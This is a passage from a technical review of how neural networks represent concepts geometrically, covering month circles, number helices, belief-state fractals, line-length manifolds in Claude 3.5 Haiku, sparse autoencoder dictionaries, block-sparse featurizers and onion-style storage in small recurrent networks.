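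This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared weights add up to about 10,000 (the number of words) if the network gives each word its own full-strength direction and filters out the interference, but about 1,000 (the number of dimensions) if it keeps only the main patterns of correlation. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty on large weights, which therefore favours the circle.

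The circle disappears when the network has enough dimensions. In an experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features sat in opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the Wikipedia networks, the circle of months disappeared at a smaller width than the ordered arrangement of Roman numerals did.

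Karkada's embeddings keep the circle at any width because they are trained to reproduce word co-occurrence. Prieto's autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input words, and with enough dimensions it can do this without storing how they are related. A language model is more like the embeddings in this respect, because it has to predict which words come next. So I would not expect the month circle to disappear just because a language model is wider, though neither group tested this.

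### Distances along a curve

Neither account guarantees that distances on the curve match distances in the concept. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which they do. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days between them, and assume that each value has its own point on the curve. They scale all the vectors to length one. Suppose that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends smoothly on their squared distance, as g(d²). The squared distance between the two vectors is then

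2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) × d²,

so a short step of length d in the concept becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0)) × d in activation space. Adding up the steps along any path gives the theorem: lengths along the curve equal lengths in the concept, multiplied by one constant. For example, if similarity falls as 1 − 2d², the constant is 2. Only nearby values have to meet the condition, which is why the curve can bend freely while its lengths keep their meaning.

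The exponential decline in Karkada's theory doesn't meet this condition because it makes similarity fall in proportion to d rather than d². As a result, the curve's measured length keeps growing as one samples it more finely. This is hard to notice with one point per month or year, but it means the two theories can't both be exactly right about the same curve.

To test the theorem, Modell and colleagues estimated lengths by adding up the steps between neighbouring points. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. For colours, the match with the colour wheel was weaker. GPT-2 had the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order, but the lengths did not match the number of years between them. They matched, with a correlation of 0.99, only after the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year),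 where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, although a model could plausibly separate recent years more finely. For the dates and colours, they also had to project the points onto a few PCA directions, and the directions they discarded often had clear structure too.

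Modell and colleagues also suggest why it might be useful for a curve to bend through extra dimensions. If a value z lies on a simple arc, a linear function can read z from it. If the curve also has coordinates that vary with z² and z³, a linear function can compute any cubic polynomial of z. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues report that each additional wave lets a linear probe read the year more precisely, with the squared error falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves. Ripples that come from the data may therefore still be useful to later layers.

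### Numbers on a helix

Closeness in meaning can't fully explain how models represent numbers. It would put 14 next to 15, but language models also put 14 close to 24. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...],

with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that they fitted to the activations. The first coordinate, a itself, separates numbers such as 14 and 24 that share a position on the circle of period 10. A line plus one circle is an ordinary helix, and this version has four circles sharing one line.

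They tested the fit on sums of two numbers below 100. In a prompt with the wrong first number, they replaced the activation at that number with the helix value for the right one and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer. Copying the whole activation raised it by 8.34, the top nine PCA directions by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the method doesn't succeed merely by being flexible.

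The helix is only part of the representation. It did worse than the PCA directions on dividing by 5 and rounding down, on multiplying by 1.5, and on solving x − a = 0 for x. The last task only requires the model to repeat a number, so something other than the helix must help with that.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Other shapes come from what a model has to infer. Suppose a machine is in a hidden state, A or B, and prints x with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who initially considers the two states equally likely and sees an x should give A a probability of 0.8. If the machine then switches state with probability 0.1, the observer's probability for A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before the next symbol. Such a machine is a hidden Markov model, and the observer's probabilities for A and B are a belief state.

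With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each symbol moves every point of the triangle by a fixed rule, often into a smaller region. Applying these rules repeatedly can produce a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and used a linear map to recover this fractal from the residual stream. The transformers were trained only to predict the next symbol from the earlier ones. To predict well, they had to distinguish histories that lead to different beliefs, and the fractal is the set of those beliefs. A table of word pairs has no such structure, because a belief depends on the whole sequence.

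*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its next-number probabilities roughly matched that distribution. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 moved the layer 14 activations along a smooth curve, and varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 moved them along another curve, perpendicular to the first. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted standard deviation first increased and took about 300 tokens to settle.

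The "belief" these curves record is the distribution the model predicts, not how certain it is about the mean. After seeing 1,000 numbers, an ideal observer would know the mean almost exactly but still predict a spread of 100. The temporary widening after the jump is a better sign of uncertainty.

Points between the means on this curve have an obvious meaning, unlike points between weekdays, because a mean of 350 lies between 300 and 400. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes for a set of means and found they could estimate the probe for 350 from its neighbours without training it. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked less and less well for pairs further along the curve, so no single direction measures the mean along the whole curve.

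They also steered the last layer from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predicted distribution became much too wide, while steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. The task itself doesn't require a curve. Apart from terms that are the same for every n, the log-probability of the number n under a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ is

nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²),

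which is linear in μ when σ is fixed. A model whose scores followed this formula could shift the mean along a straight line without changing the spread (ignoring the rescaling before the output). Llama evidently arranges its activations differently, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

### The same shape with and without a use

Like GPT-2, word embedding models represent the months in a circle even though they never do calendar arithmetic.

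Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show the same for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*. They looked for Fourier spikes, which indicate that the vectors for successive numbers partly repeat with a fixed period. Every language model and word embedding they examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, even though they involve no learned representation. The spikes in the counts are presumably there because people write round numbers more often.

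A spike doesn't even guarantee that one can read off the last digit. Suppose a network places each number on a line at A × (last digit) + B × (the remaining digits). With A = 1 and B = 0.01, 19 is at 9.01 and 28 is at 8.02, and the last digits of all numbers below 1,000 fall into separate groups. With B = 1, 19 and 28 are both at 10. The spike at period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the average position for each last digit, and the averages for consecutive digits are A apart whatever B is.

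Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and used linear probes to predict each number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance even though its spike at period 10 was larger. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared, the transformer still had the spikes but its score fell to chance. When they allowed only one number in each training sequence, it scored 45, so the words around a number provide part of the information and other numbers provide more.

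Training on arithmetic can also create periodic structure directly. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers spanned several tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfect. When every number fitted into one token, the representation varied with the training method and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the periods that emerged were 3, 5 and 15.

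The researchers call the separable structure "functional", although they tested it mainly with probes. They have some indirect evidence that the network uses it, since the transformer trained on normal text later learned addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. They also criticise earlier studies, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from spikes in a spectrum. That criticism is fair when the spectrum is the only evidence, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and saw accuracy collapse.

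Prieto and colleagues used this kind of removal to identify geometry that a task requires. They trained one small network on modular addition and another to give the compass direction between two US cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations that the networks could learn. The first network still formed circles, and the second still formed a map. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers kept only the dimensions of the circles or map, and when they removed only those dimensions.

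| Network | Unchanged | Only the circles or map kept | Circles or map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| City directions | 98% | 93% | 22% |

In a plot, these circles would look much like the month circle that the same researchers found in the word autoencoder, which came from correlations in the text. Knowing where a shape came from also doesn't tell us whether the network uses it. The month circle in Llama probably comes from text statistics, but changing the input month's position on it changes the model's answer.

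Two language models trained on similar text should both represent the months as a circle, even if later training rewarded them for very different behaviour. An analyst who found the circle would therefore learn about the text they share, but nothing about how their goals differ.

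## How dictionaries of single directions record curved features

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains only single directions, so it represents a curve with overlapping entries, each active on one stretch. An analyst who doesn't already know that a network arranges a concept on a curve will probably see that concept as a list of separate entries. The length of the list depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network.

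### Why the list grows

Extra dictionary entries lower the sparsity penalty. Take points on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary with four entries, pointing east, north, west and south. To reproduce the north-east point (0.71, 0.71), the autoencoder uses the east and north entries at a strength of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A fifth entry pointing north-east would reduce the total to 1. Perfect reconstruction over the whole circle takes an average total strength of 1.27 with four evenly spaced entries, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so further entries keep lowering the total, but by less and less.

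*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes the same pattern in trained autoencoders, which could put dozens of entries on a circle before the loss levelled off. It raises the concern that these entries displace entries for rarer features. Suppose a circle is active on 10% of tokens and a rare feature on one token in 100,000. If another entry on the circle cuts the loss on the circle's tokens by 0.001, the average loss falls by 0.0001. An entry for the rare feature could cut the average by at most about 0.00001, so training favours the circle. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features, because most of the other entries went to a single curved feature.

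This depends on the shape of the feature. When the researchers let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, as it might if radius represents intensity, the autoencoders no longer covered the curve in this way, and adding more entries soon stopped helping. The paper does not establish which case is closer to real networks.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) follows a curved feature through a whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Much of the text that models train on has lines of a fixed maximum width, and to predict it well a model has to detect when a line is full. The model receives only a list of token numbers, without the margin that a person can see.

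In one test prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model predicts "tin".

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, a little like a helix. Six PCA directions capture 95% of the curve's variance.

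The researchers first found this curve as a set of separate dictionary entries. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million entries. Ten of these entries respond smoothly to the character count. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two entries are active at most character counts, and the entries for higher counts cover wider ranges. Adding up only these ten entries reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the entries' directions.

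The model also uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that contains it greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers changed only those six dimensions.

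### Why the curve ripples

If the model used one direction, all 150 counts would lie on a line. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the line would be very long. Transformers also rescale activations before most computations, which removes much of the difference between long vectors of different lengths. Using 150 perpendicular directions would make the counts easy to tell apart but take up far too much of the space. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between these two options.

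A circle shows what the bending achieves. On an ordinary circle, two positions separated by an angle Δ have a cosine similarity of cos Δ. Now add a constant and a second wave that goes round twice as fast, so that the position θ becomes

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every vector still has length one, but the similarity is now

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

Two positions ten degrees apart are about 40% further from each other than on the ordinary circle, which makes them easier to distinguish. But this arrangement needs three more dimensions, and similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. It drops to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at 108 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and they found it in the model's vectors for character counts.

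They describe rippled curves as optimal, which is true of a simplified problem where each count should be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others, and only a few dimensions are available. The mathematics is much the same as in Karkada's account of the months, but there the table of similarities comes from which words occur together, and no such table contains a running character count.

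The model builds this curve by adding the outputs of several attention heads. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum is curved. Five of these heads are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises the R² to 0.97.

### Detecting the end of the line

To calculate how much room is left, the model uses attention heads to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. A head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and draws most of its information from the tokens whose vectors have the largest dot product with the current token's.

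Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count curve against the width curve. Suppose a count of i lies at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a width of k at 2k degrees. If a head turns the counts by 20 degrees, the dot product is

cos(2(i + 10 − k)°)

The head's score is highest when exactly ten characters remain, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 90. If the character count and the line width were each represented along a single direction, the head could only multiply them. A count of 70 in a 90-character line would then score 6,300, and a count of 40 in a 50-character line would score only 2,000, even though the first line has 20 characters left and the second has 10.

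In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's rotation, the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

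The account also helped Gurnee and colleagues find a way to break the mechanism. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, and in records of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to the marker too, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

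### One computation, two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the list of entries and the curve describe the same thing. In terms of entries, the head responds when "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and "the current line has 35 to 50" are active together. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve to line up with another. Both descriptions can be correct, up to the dictionary's reconstruction error, but the list is longer. If ten entries cover the count and another ten cover the width, the list involves 100 pairs, while the geometric account involves one rotation. The researchers call this extra work a "complexity tax".

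The curve also has a drawback, which is that plotting it requires knowing which quantity to vary. Gurnee and colleagues did not know this at first. They began with probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they had not separated the current count from the line width. They learned what to look for from the dictionary entries. For the parts of the computation that concern meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they had no geometric account and relied on the entries alone.

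Their results also give less reason to worry that a larger dictionary will divide a curve into ever smaller pieces. Dictionaries of three sizes covered the character count with very similar entries. There was some splitting, with three entries active over roughly the same range of counts but responding differently to the width of the line. This evidence comes from one curve in one model, and the researchers suggest that the entries may be stable because each line has a fixed starting point.

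### Testing five kinds of autoencoder

Bhalla and colleagues studied the problem more generally and distinguished three ways in which a dictionary can record a curve:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of entries is active everywhere on the curve, with no more entries than the curve has dimensions. A circle would need two.
- **Shattering:** each entry is active on its own stretch, with little overlap.
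- **Dilution:** many entries are active on each stretch, and the active group changes gradually along the curve.

The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of a point from each of four shapes, in a 128-dimensional space. They then trained autoencoders with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. Their main measure of how well the autoencoders captured the shapes was highest at about four active entries. The entries formed the clearest groups by shape at about 8 to 16 active entries, so the best setting depended on the measure even with artificial data.

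Bhalla and colleagues tested five common types of autoencoder, most with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations covered nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. For each concept, they picked the entries that explained the most variance, one after another, and measured how well those entries alone could reconstruct the activations. If the autoencoders captured the features, the score should level off once there are as many entries as dimensions. It kept rising well beyond that point, so they concluded that current autoencoders dilute curved features.

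That score averages over very different kinds of concepts. The temperature sentences differed only in the number of degrees, while the examples for sentence length came from varied Wikipedia text, where activations differ for many other reasons. The average may therefore overstate how scattered the simpler curves are, but the plots of individual entries also show the fragmentation. When the concept was the year, most of the autoencoders had some entries that were active for years ten apart, such as 1964, 1974 and 1984, and others that carried information about the decade.

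Bhalla and colleagues also compared the autoencoders with one another. The directions in their dictionaries matched poorly, but when the comparison used only points on a particular curve, the autoencoders arranged those points in very similar ways. This suggests that the curve is part of the network's own representation, and that how a dictionary divides it up depends more on the autoencoder.

Grouping entries that are active together can reassemble a curve afterwards. This method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found a new group for measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call it "a workaround, not a solution", because entries that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

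### Learning blocks of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary in which each entry is a block of several directions instead of a single direction. Their block-sparse featurizers take unlabelled activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and output a list of active blocks, with a strength and a position for each.

Suppose one block has the values (3, 4) and another has (1, −1). Their lengths are 5 and 1.41, so if only one block may be active, the method keeps (3, 4) whole and sets the other block to zero. Rotating the first block's axes so that (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) would not change the selection, which depends only on length. The method therefore selects whole planes and treats all directions within a plane alike. Because the values can be negative, two directions are enough to cover a full circle.

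Fel and colleagues created artificial data by summing known shapes, then measured how much of each shape's variance a single unit could reconstruct. The block methods scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99, and a standard sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. Because the researchers generated the data from the block methods' assumptions, the result shows that these methods work when those assumptions hold.

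The true features of a real network are unknown, so for DINOv3, an image model from Meta, researchers counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Identifying the active blocks takes fewer bits than identifying single directions: about 81 bits for 8 blocks out of 4,096, compared with about 247 for 24 directions out of 12,288. The total also includes the bits for the values inside the blocks, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. In the variant with perpendicular directions inside each block, two to four directions per block usually gave the shortest descriptions. In a less constrained variant, the best number was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did just as well or better.

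When the researchers allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three. They concluded that most visual concepts in this model have two to four dimensions. This conclusion is tentative because, once a block is active, specifying its other directions takes no extra information. Training therefore favors grouping features that often occur together into one block, even if they are separable in the sense of Engels and colleagues.

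The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and later work with sparse autoencoders found features for some of the angles in between. A single block covered all the angles. It also had ripples like those in the character count. A component that completed one cycle as the curve turned through 360 degrees made up 59% of the block's variance, one that completed two cycles made up 18%, and one that completed three made up 12%. The two-cycle component has the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons had seemed to respond the same way to both orientations.

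A block gives the subspace that contains a curve, but not the curve itself. Fel and colleagues had to fit a grid to the points inside a block to steer an image generator through different pretzels and hats. The images change in sensible ways, but the evidence is mostly visual. They also suspect that blocks would work poorly for language and video, whose features may be hierarchical or unfold over time. It is therefore still unclear whether the method can replace sparse autoencoders in language models.

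### Fitting a curve to labelled examples

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for its curve directly. The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) takes pairs of an activation x and a concept value z, such as the activation for a song and the song's release year. It produces a smooth curve in activation space and a linear map that takes any activation to a point near the curve.

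An ordinary linear probe tries to predict z itself. Modell's probe also chooses which function of z to predict, by minimising the sum over all examples of

(f(z) − w · x − b)²

plus penalties for large weights w and for a function f that wiggles too much. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f(z) = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. After finding the best function f₁, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A final regression finds the vector u that goes with each function, and the curve is

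φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + ...

For a concept on a circle, the first two functions might be the cosine and sine of the angle.

Modell tried this on Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States, training on half of each set. After rotation, the functions for time roughly separated the decades, and many of those for places picked out individual states. The predictions were far from exact, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new examples for the five rotated time functions at layer 16.

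To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title and asked for the release year. This made the model more likely to give a year within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. Modell compared the results with the unsteered model, so they don't show that following the curve works better than moving along a single direction.

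The method needs labels, perhaps tens of thousands for large models. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. Release years probably violate this assumption. Disco songs, for example, cluster in the 1970s, so the fitted curve may include some information about genre.

### How many words a curve receives

The number of features used to describe a concept can vary widely with the method. For the character count in Claude, a linear probe gives one direction, PCA gives six, and the crosscoder gives ten entries. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 separate probes, one for each count. The geometric account describes the count with a single curve. Even when the number of functions is fixed, as with the five for release years, a researcher can rotate them to get either smooth waves or rough decades.

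The choice of description is not arbitrary, because every description has to fit the same activations, and some are shorter or more accurate than others. But a method for extracting features is a hypothesis about how a model structures its representations, as Fel, Kowal and Byun point out in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. An analyst who finds ten entries for line length and one for cats therefore can't conclude that line length is ten times as important in the model, or even that the ten entries represent ten separate concepts.

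## Features stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

A dictionary of single directions can cover the character-count curve because the vectors for 40 characters and 70 characters point in different directions. Some small recurrent networks instead store the tokens of a sequence along shared directions and mark each token's position by the size of its vector. The vector for a token in third place is a smaller copy of the vector for the same token in first place. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) calls this an onion representation because the largest layer hides the others and has to be removed first.

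### Repeating a list from memory

The networks received a list of one to nine symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 30 with repeats allowed, followed by a start marker. They then had to output the same symbols in the same order. Each symbol a network produced became its next input.

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, the hidden state. It can't look back at earlier tokens as a transformer can, so when the list ends, the hidden state has to contain all of it. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by the rule

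h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector u_t is a candidate for the new state, computed from the current symbol and the old state. The update gate z_t has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A channel keeps its old value if its number is 0 and takes the candidate's value if it is 1.

The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 channels on a million random lists. On new lists, the smallest network was completely correct 95% of the time, the 64-channel network 97%, and the larger ones were almost always completely correct.

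### Three guesses about the hidden state

The first guess was that each position has its own subspace. To test it, Csordás and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search that rotates the hidden state and assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position. For example, they would run the network on "X d Y c" and on "b 4 a 1", copy the dimensions for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first, and check whether the output was exactly "b d a c". The intervention worked well in networks with 512 or more channels and almost never in those with 128 or fewer.

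The second guess was that the network stores each pair of neighbouring symbols in its own subspace. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because after producing "d" it could find the stored pair that begins with "d" and output the other half. This can't be the whole method, because in "d a d c" the symbol "d" begins two pairs. The pair subspaces explained the 256-channel networks and about half of the edits at 128 channels, but they failed at 64 and 48 channels.

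In the network with 1,024 channels, each channel's update gate closed abruptly at a particular position, which froze the channel's current value. In the 64-channel network, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested the third guess, the onion.

Gates can set a symbol's size. In a single channel, if we ignore the candidate's dependence on the old state, a symbol's weight in the final state is its own gate value multiplied by (1 − z) for every later step. Gates of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give the three symbols weights of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.10, while a constant gate of 0.5 would give 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The first symbol has the largest weight in the first case only because the gate closes as the list goes on.

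The table shows how often edits based on each guess produced exactly the intended list, averaged over five training runs.

| Channels | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

### Three tokens in one number

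A smaller example shows why subspaces can't find this code. Suppose there are only two symbols, +1 and −1, and the whole memory is a single number. The network adds the first token at a scale of 1, the second at ½ and the third at ¼. The list (+1, −1, +1) becomes

1 − ½ + ¼ = 0.75

The eight possible lists have eight different sums, so the number always identifies the list.

| Sum | First | Second | Third |
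|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | + | + | + |
| 1.25 | + | + | − |
| 0.75 | + | − | + |
| 0.25 | + | − | − |
| −0.25 | − | + | + |
| −0.75 | − | + | − |
| −1.25 | − | − | + |
| −1.75 | − | − | − |

The sign of the sum gives the first token, because the other two add up to at most ¾ and can't outweigh it. The third token is much harder to read because it alternates all the way down the table. The best single threshold, with sums above 1.5 classified as + and those below as −, is correct for 5 of the 8 lists. Accuracy is lower for longer lists. With nine tokens, the last one alternates across 512 sums, and the best threshold is correct for 257, barely better than guessing.

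Peeling recovers every token exactly. The sum 0.75 is positive, so the first token is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.25, so the second token is −1. Subtracting its contribution of −0.5 leaves 0.25, so the third token is +1.

Feedback during the repeat phase gives a recurrent network an easy way to retrieve symbols stored at different scales. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that symbol as its next input, and subtracts it from the state. The next symbol then has the largest scale.

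Csordás and colleagues built a model that does this with vectors in place of +1 and −1. Each new symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. When the list ends, the scale restarts at −1, so that each symbol that comes back as input cancels its own earlier contribution. They trained only the symbols' vectors and the output layer, and all five runs reached perfect accuracy. They chose a factor below ½ so that a symbol outweighs everything after it, however long the list is, because the later scales (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on, relative to the symbol's own) never add up to more than 0.67.

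### Editing one layer

To test for an onion in a trained GRU, the researchers learned a vector x for each of the 30 symbols and a scale for each position j:

s = gγ^j + βj + b

They then replaced a symbol at position j by changing the state h to

h′ = h + s ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

The parameters g, γ, β and b each have one value per channel. With γ between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks by a constant factor from one position to the next, while the other two terms allow a steady drift and a fixed offset. In a channel with g = 2, γ = ½ and β = b = 0, positions 1, 2 and 3 have the scales 1, ½ and ¼ from the toy example. Changing the second token in that example from −1 to +1 adds ½ × 2 = 1, which raises the sum from 0.75 to 1.75, the value for (+1, +1, +1).

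These are the edits in the last row of the first table. As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, so the scale rose by one at each position in every channel. Accuracy fell to 21%.

The onion edit also succeeds 94% of the time with 1,024 channels, where every position has its own subspace, so two descriptions of one network can both pass this test. Csordás and colleagues think the formula can imitate gates that shut at different times because each channel has its own rate of decay. A successful onion edit therefore doesn't show by itself that a network uses an onion. The case that the small networks use onions also depends on both subspace searches having failed.

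The search might have failed only because it doesn't work on small states. To check, the researchers trained more GRUs, this time without feedback while they repeated the list. With 64 channels, the pair subspaces now worked 95% of the time and the onion edit only 41%, so the search can find subspaces in a network of this size when they exist.

Because the channels decay at separate rates, a token's direction can also change. Suppose a token has the vector (1, 1), and its first channel shrinks to ½ and then ¼ while its second shrinks to 0.8 and then 0.64. The vector's angle moves from 45 degrees to 58 and then 69. The onion formula allows some rotation along with the shrinking, and we can't tell from the edits alone how much each contributes.

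### The property that fails

The onion representation keeps one of Olah's two properties, addition, but loses the other, scaling. The hidden state is still approximately a sum of one contribution per token, so replacing the second token changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other tokens are. But a vector's length encodes the symbol's position rather than its intensity or certainty. In the toy code, a vector of twice the length means that the same symbol came one place earlier.

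If "a in first place" and "a in second place" are treated as different features, each with its own fixed vector, the state is a sum of feature vectors, which Garg and colleagues call linear representation. In a strict onion, though, the vectors for the same symbol at different positions are parallel. Any reading vector that responds to one also responds to the others, so the features are not linearly accessible. Ordinary superposition avoids this problem by using at least slightly different directions, but it would suit a full list poorly because nine features are active at once.

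Sharing directions greatly reduces the number a network needs. Storing every symbol at every position in its own direction would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper rounds this to 300), but the state has only 64 channels. An onion needs only 30 directions. Results from the smallest networks support this explanation, because the 48-channel GRUs without feedback, which can't easily peel, were the only ones that failed to learn the task well.

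### What a probe can read

The researchers also trained several kinds of probe to recover the whole list from the final hidden state. The table gives the share of lists that each probe recovered from networks with 64 channels.

| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Small feed-forward network | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
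| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

The onion probe predicts the symbol that currently dominates the state, subtracts that symbol's vector at the scale for its position, and then predicts again. It scores 96% in the right-hand column, so, like the onion edit, it also works on networks that store the list in another way.

The left-hand column shows that negative results can mislead. An analyst who tried only the first two probes would probably conclude that this network doesn't remember the list, although it can repeat 97% of lists perfectly. A more flexible probe hardly helps if it has to read every position at once. In the toy code with nine tokens, for example, a function that reads the last token directly from the sum has to change its answer 511 times.

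Csordás and colleagues write that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion representation. The 25% in the table suggests that reading one is very difficult but not impossible, since a recurrent decoder could in principle subtract its own guesses internally.

### A featurizer for onions

If an onion has no directions to list, an analyst needs another way to describe its features. Csordás and colleagues use a featurizer, an invertible function that translates an activation into a set of separately adjustable features. When features are directions, the featurizer can be a rotation. For an onion it is

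F(h) = (x₁, x₂, ..., x_L, r), where r = h − (s₁ ⊙ x₁ + s₂ ⊙ x₂ + ... + s_L ⊙ x_L)

Here x_j is the vector of the symbol that the onion probe reads at position j, s_j is the scale for that position, and r is the part the symbols don't explain. Translating back means adding the scaled symbols to r. (The paper's version of r starts the sum at the second symbol, which would count the first symbol twice in this step.)

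In the toy code, 0.75 becomes (+1, −1, +1) with no remainder. Changing the second feature to +1 and translating back gives 1.75, the same as the direct edit. The two methods agree in general, so the edits in the first table also test the featurizer.

The probe is only about 98% accurate, but because the translation includes r, translating an activation and then translating it back always returns the original, even if the probe misreads a symbol. The paper, by contrast, predicts some reconstruction loss from the probe's errors. A misreading matters when someone edits that position, because they then subtract the wrong symbol's vector.

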